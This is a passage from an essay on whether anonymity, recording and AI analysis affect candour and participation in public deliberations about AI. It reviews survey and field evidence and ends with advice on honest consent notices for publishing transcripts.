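The best-documented cases of pressure in AI policy involve people who were never anonymous. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would correct its exit documents. The company then released most former employees from the restriction.

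In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised its plans to restructure. The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed those plans. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had supported a California bill on AI safety, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

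Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. He said that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, that this raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation gives OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about funding, but a less convincing one to ask for messages about legislation, if Calvin described the request accurately. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI had subpoenaed the group for details of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, former employees and members of the public. A request that broad could expose people who had spoken to a group privately, even though the group itself was well known.

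As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of someone identifying an anonymous participant in a deliberation about AI and then pressuring them. Better anonymisation would not have helped Calvin or Johnston, who campaigned under their own names. Their cases show that a company may use legal means to find out whom its critics have been talking to, but not how often anyone tries to identify participants from a transcript.

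A court could subpoena an organiser's recordings, or the key that links numbered speakers to names, if they were relevant to a lawsuit. An organiser can limit what it would have to hand over by deciding in advance when to delete the key, and deleting it on schedule. Once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, it may no longer be allowed to delete anything.

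## Surveys and experiments on anonymity and candour

Participants in a deliberation may hold back because they think someone could trace their words to them, even if nobody tries. Candour, or what people are willing to say once they take part, is harder to measure than participation. An organiser can count refusals, but a member who attends every session and never mentions a dispute with an employer looks the same in the transcript as one who had no dispute. To detect the difference, researchers have to give similar people different beliefs about who can identify them, then compare what they say.

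The best-known study of surveillance, Penney's *Chilling Effects*, measures Wikipedia traffic, not candour or participation. It counted visits to privacy-sensitive articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the US government's online surveillance. The Washington Times (2016) reports that the study covered 48 articles, on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban. Traffic fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive.

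This is real behaviour, and the larger fall for sensitive topics is consistent with readers being afraid. But news events also affect how many people read about terrorism, and looking something up alone is very different from speaking in a room of people who know your name.

### Real-name checks in South Korea

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify users' identities before they could post. The sites didn't have to display real names, and most let people keep their nicknames. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* compared a political forum that used nicknames with a newspaper's forum that already showed real names.

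The share of posts on the nickname forum that contained swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. Over the same weeks of 2006, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The newspaper's forum hardly changed. Cho and Kim also report that the share of posts with slanderous expressions fell from 31% to 23% on the nickname forum, but their counts imply a smaller fall, to about 28%.

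The total number of people posting on the nickname forum did not fall. But only 31% of those who had posted in the month before the law posted again the following month, compared with 37% a year earlier, and the drop was clearest among people who had posted just once. On the newspaper's forum, the share who came back was higher than the year before. The nickname forum may therefore have lost some occasional contributors while others took their place.

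It is less clear whose language changed. In the totals, frequent posters appeared to swear less, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals, they found that one-time posters swore less and frequent posters did not. Many existing users had already verified their identities when they signed up, so the law may have changed how traceable they felt more than how traceable they were.

After a South Korean law required real names online, malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to a study by the country's regulator (Poynter, 2012). The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. The judges thought it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment (Lee, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, 2012). The court also rejected real-name checks on posts about parties and candidates during election campaigns (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name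 Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021).

The court was weighing rights, so it didn't need to measure how much dissent had disappeared. Counting swear words doesn't measure that loss, because a forum with less swearing may contain fewer criticisms or the same ones in politer words.

### Pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules on commenters' identities twice. Until December 2013, readers could comment under any name and easily create new accounts. The site then made new users verify their accounts through Facebook but let them keep a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved to Facebook's comment system, which showed users' Facebook names and could copy their comments to their Facebook pages.

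Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, analysed 45 million comments from all three periods. They separate three properties that people often lump together as "anonymity":

- **Traceability** is whether someone, such as the website or the police, can link a comment to a real person.
- **Durability** is how hard it is to drop one identity and start another.
- **Connectedness** is whether a comment follows its author into other parts of life, such as work or family.

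The first change made identities more durable, and the second, a switch to Facebook names, also made them connected. Moore and colleagues scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", their stand-in for how well people give reasons. Among 47,657 users who commented both before and after the first change, the score rose by 0.24. For comparison, an earlier study found a difference of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. After the second change, the score fell among the 8,805 users the researchers could still follow. The number of commenters also dropped sharply over the whole period, partly because the site had removed fake accounts.

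This is good evidence that a stable pseudonym can support thoughtful discussion at least as well as a real name, but weak evidence about candour. The score rises with long words and tentative words such as "perhaps", and falls with negations and words of certainty such as "absolutely", so a nervous commenter who hedged a blunt objection would score higher. The 8,805 users had also shown their Facebook profiles on the site before the second change, so they had less anonymity to lose than most.

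Numbering the speakers in a published transcript gives each one a lasting pseudonym. Online, a lasting pseudonym gives people a reputation to protect. Assembly members already answer to each other in the room, so the numbers add little accountability, but they let a reader link everything a member said.

### When nobody can trace an answer

Survey researchers have tested candour more directly by asking sensitive questions in a way that hides each person's answer. In one common method, half the respondents say how many of four harmless statements are true of them, without saying which. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people, but the researcher can't tell who they are.

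Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2016) compared a "veiled" method of this kind with ordinary questions in online experiments. Under the veiled method, respondents were 67% more likely to say they disapproved of an openly gay manager and 71% more likely to say employers should be allowed to discriminate by sexual orientation. These are relative increases, so 67% could mean a rise from 6% to 10% or from 30% to 50%. The sample was large but not representative. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence that traceability changes what people say, even in a survey, with no neighbour or employer listening.

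It also shows that candour isn't always welcome. Anonymity might help an assembly member admit to breaking an employer's rules on AI, but it might equally help them express contempt for the people sitting opposite.

Stronger protection doesn't always produce more honesty. In randomised response, another way of hiding answers, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Researchers can then estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes" as 2*y* − 1, where *y* is the share who say "yes". John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, ran nine experiments and found that this protection can backfire because people worry that others will read an innocent "yes" as a confession.

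Suppose that 10% of workers have broken a rule. If everyone follows the coin-toss instructions, 55% say "yes" and the formula gives the correct 10%. If one in five of the innocent workers whose coin lands heads says "no" anyway, only 46% say "yes" and the estimate becomes minus 8%. Differential privacy also relies on random noise, so an organiser who offers its mathematical guarantee should find out whether participants understand it before expecting them to speak more freely.

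Privacy can also change who replies to a survey, and this is easy to mistake for a change in candour. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, sent surveys on subjects such as sexual assault and mental health to 324 male veterans of the first Gulf War under three levels of privacy. Response rates ranged from 56% to 63%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 108 men per group. But the kinds of men who replied differed between groups, so if one group reported more assaults, the reason might be either greater honesty or a higher number of assaults among its members.

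### Asking people to share their words

The evidence suggests that asking people for permission to publish their interviews rarely puts them off, though researchers often worry that it will. Cummings, Zagrodney and Day (2015), in *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, randomly gave 278 people a consent form with or without a passage saying that their data might become public. Nobody in either group declined. When asked directly, 24% said such a policy would make them less likely to take part in a study, and 26% said more likely.

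One reason nobody objected may be that few people read the form closely. Of those whose form contained the passage, 53% weren't sure whether they had seen it, and 34% of those whose form lacked it thought they had seen it. In a small repeat of the study, people spent an average of 26 seconds on a form of about 500 words, and reading all of it in that time would take a speed of more than 1,100 words a minute.

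*Psychometrics Anonymous* (Eberlen, Nicaise and colleagues, 2019) also tested whether people answer differently when told that researchers will share their data publicly. Its two experiments, with 193 people on a Brussels campus and 543 online, compared participants who were told this with others who were told their data would not be shared publicly. Only one person in the campus study refused. The notice made no detectable difference to personality scores, attempts to look good or careless answering.

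This is reassuring about questionnaires, but the campus consent form told both groups that nobody could identify them from their answers. The experiment therefore tested sharing under a promise of anonymity, which an organiser can't honestly make about a transcript full of personal stories. *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* says its authors' first two laboratory experiments suggested that only near-certain disclosure made people less willing to join a hypothetical study. The effect was stronger for sensitive topics.

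People who have given interviews on sensitive subjects are often willing to have them shared. For *Qualitative Data Sharing*, VandeVusse, Mueller and Karcher asked 64 women they had interviewed about abortion for permission to share the interviews with identifying details removed. The vast majority agreed, mostly because they wanted to help others. But 16 of them showed an incomplete or mistaken understanding of what sharing meant, and the researchers chose not to archive those interviews. In *Research Participant Views regarding Qualitative Data Sharing*, most of 30 people who had taken part in sensitive studies supported sharing provided that it stayed among researchers, so their support does not extend to putting transcripts on the open web.

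Researchers don't know whether people say less in an interview because others may read it. Gowie, Tsakalaki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 sources for *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* and found no attempt to measure how a sharing request affects self-censorship. High consent rates don't show whether people held back, since someone can agree to publication and then leave out whatever they don't want published.

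### Recording and AI analysis

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a microphone, an automatic transcript or a model that sorts what people say. An organiser could test these effects by randomly assigning small groups to discuss the same question with only a human note-taker, with a recording that people transcribe, or with a recording that a model transcribes and analyses. Independent observers could count personal stories and minority opinions, and members could then report in an anonymous survey what they had left unsaid.

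One assembly would be too small for this experiment. Each condition would need about 300 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of members who tell a personal story, and more in practice because members of a group influence each other. Several assemblies would have to run the same experiment and pool their results.

People could be more or less candid with a model than with a human interviewer. Some may tell a model things they would keep from a person because it doesn't look shocked or gossip with colleagues. Claude's interviewees told it about illnesses and bereavements, but Anthropic had no human interviewers for comparison. Any gain in candour is probably smaller in a group discussion, where the other members hear everything. This candour would also be risky if people forgot that an organisation stores the conversation.

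### The German survey on AI-run deliberation

There is better evidence on whether AI puts people off taking part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as summarising content, checking facts and translating. Three of the tasks were randomly assigned to AI and three to humans, and after each one people said how interested they would be in joining such a session.

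Giving a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). The average rating was 3.95 with a standard deviation of 1.98, so the effect was clear but small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. Ratings of the deliberation's quality fell by a similar amount.

The penalty depended on what people already thought of AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each point on a scale of perceived AI risks, and shrank for people who saw more benefits in AI. Someone with otherwise average attitudes would have to score about 2.3 points below average on the risk scale to show no penalty.

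Privacy concerns might explain some of this, but the survey didn't measure them. Its questions about AI risks covered the economy, international security, state capacity, election campaigns and threats to human existence. People disliked AI summaries but rated AI fact-checking much like human fact-checking, even though a fact-checking model also has to process what everyone says. This is weak evidence against privacy as the main reason. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest instead that people want recognition from other humans when they speak.

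The respondents were also reacting to descriptions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) contrasts the survey with a study of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind model that writes group statements from people's opinions. The study involved 5,734 UK residents, and participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. The two results are compatible, since people may be less inclined to sign up for AI mediation but still like it once they have tried it. Those who tried the Habermas Machine had already agreed to take part. Neither study measured whether people spoke less openly.

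### Who would be missing from an AI consultation

Losing a few people who distrust AI would be a modest problem in consultations on most subjects, but it is a bigger one in a consultation about AI, because their distrust is part of what the organiser wants to learn about.

Suppose that half the public is sceptical of AI, and that 8% of the sceptics accept an invitation compared with 10% of everyone else. Sceptics then make up 44% of the participants. If a quarter of them keep their doubts to themselves, only 33% of the participants express scepticism, although 50% of the public shares it. In general, if *s* is the sceptical share of the public, *a* and *b* are the acceptance rates of sceptics and others, and *c* is the share of participating sceptics who speak up:

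expressed scepticism = *sac* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

An organiser can correct for the difference in acceptance rates by asking people about their attitudes to AI when recruiting them, then choosing or weighting participants accordingly, but weighting cannot recover what participants decide not to say.

People with the most to lose would probably fall silent first, such as employees who have seen a safety problem, workers who use AI against their employer's rules, or people whose unusual illness would identify them. Their silence would skew the findings in different directions. If employees keep quiet about rushed testing, the industry looks safer than it is, and if workers hide their use of AI, the technology looks less common and perhaps less useful than it is. Gowie and colleagues found that researchers had raised a similar worry, that interview archives may come to favour less sensitive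 stories, but that nobody had proposed a remedy.

### The case for using names

Organisers have good reasons to want names. They must check that participants are eligible and that nobody takes part twice. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which anonymous comments were less civil, and the results from South Korea are consistent with this. Listeners may also reasonably give more weight to a claim about a hospital if they know the speaker runs it.

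Real names don't reliably produce good behaviour. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a review of the research, argues that the effect of anonymity depends on moderation and group norms. Where people are strongly polarised, real names may even help misinformation spread.

Organisers can also check identities without publishing them, as the Korean nickname forum and the Huffington Post did. This keeps out duplicate accounts but creates a list that someone could steal. Poynter notes that hackers attacked Korean websites while the real-name law was in force, presumably for the identities they held. Assembly organisers therefore have another reason to delete the key to their speaker numbers on schedule.

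The Chatham House rule is a useful compromise for discussion in the room. Members know who is speaking and can challenge each other. Afterwards they may repeat what someone said but not reveal who said it, so people outside are less likely to connect a remark to its author.

Some participants want credit for what they said, and removing their names against their wishes would be patronising. An organiser can offer to attribute contributions by name, as long as it doesn't treat this as a purely personal choice. If Maureen, the invented bus driver, puts her name to her story, she also identifies the two grandsons who lived with her in the hostel. Gowie and colleagues found no published suggestion for protecting the other people in a participant's story. The organiser could at least ask Maureen to approve a version that leaves out her grandsons.

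### What an honest consent notice can promise

An organiser can promise things it controls, such as which details it will remove, who will receive the transcript and when it will delete the recordings. It can't promise that nobody will ever identify a speaker. A notice for an assembly might say:

> We will remove your name before we publish the transcript. Someone may still recognise you from what you say or how you say it, and better AI may make this easier. We cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. You can take part without appearing in the published transcript.

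To keep the promise in the last sentence, the organiser would also have to remove passages where other members repeat someone's story, or explain that it can't.

Small choices of wording in consent forms matter. *Publishing publicly available interview data* describes a study whose consent form gave the audience as "researchers", although the researcher then explained aloud that anyone could read the interviews, including journalists. In older forms, according to *Barriers and facilitators to qualitative data sharing in the United States*, researchers often promised to destroy their data or never let outsiders see it, which rules out sharing later. Organisers who aren't sure whether they will publish should say so.

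A notice that people skim in 26 seconds protects the organiser more than the participant. VandeVusse and colleagues suggest asking participants to explain data sharing in their own words, and withholding the transcripts of those who can't. A facilitator could check this with each assembly member in a couple of minutes. It would be harder in an online consultation with 50,000 respondents, where organisers might have to rely on a single question about who will be able to read the answers.

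The timing of the request for permission affects candour as well as understanding. Some of the sources that Gowie and colleagues reviewed recommend asking for permission to share only after the interview, when people know what they have said and the request can no longer make them hold back. But participants who don't know in advance that publication is possible can't choose their words accordingly, and EU law requires organisations to tell people who will receive their personal data at the time they collect it. An organiser can explain the possible uses at the start and ask for permission to publish at the end. Members could then read their own passages and withdraw any they regret.

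Warnings may still reduce candour, and nobody has measured by how much in a deliberation. Some of that reduction would be desirable, such as a nurse leaving out the name of the hospital, but the assembly would lose evidence it needed if the nurse decided not to mention the faulty AI system at all. An organiser could help by giving examples of details to omit, such as names, exact dates and news events, and by offering a private way to report anything too risky to say in the group.
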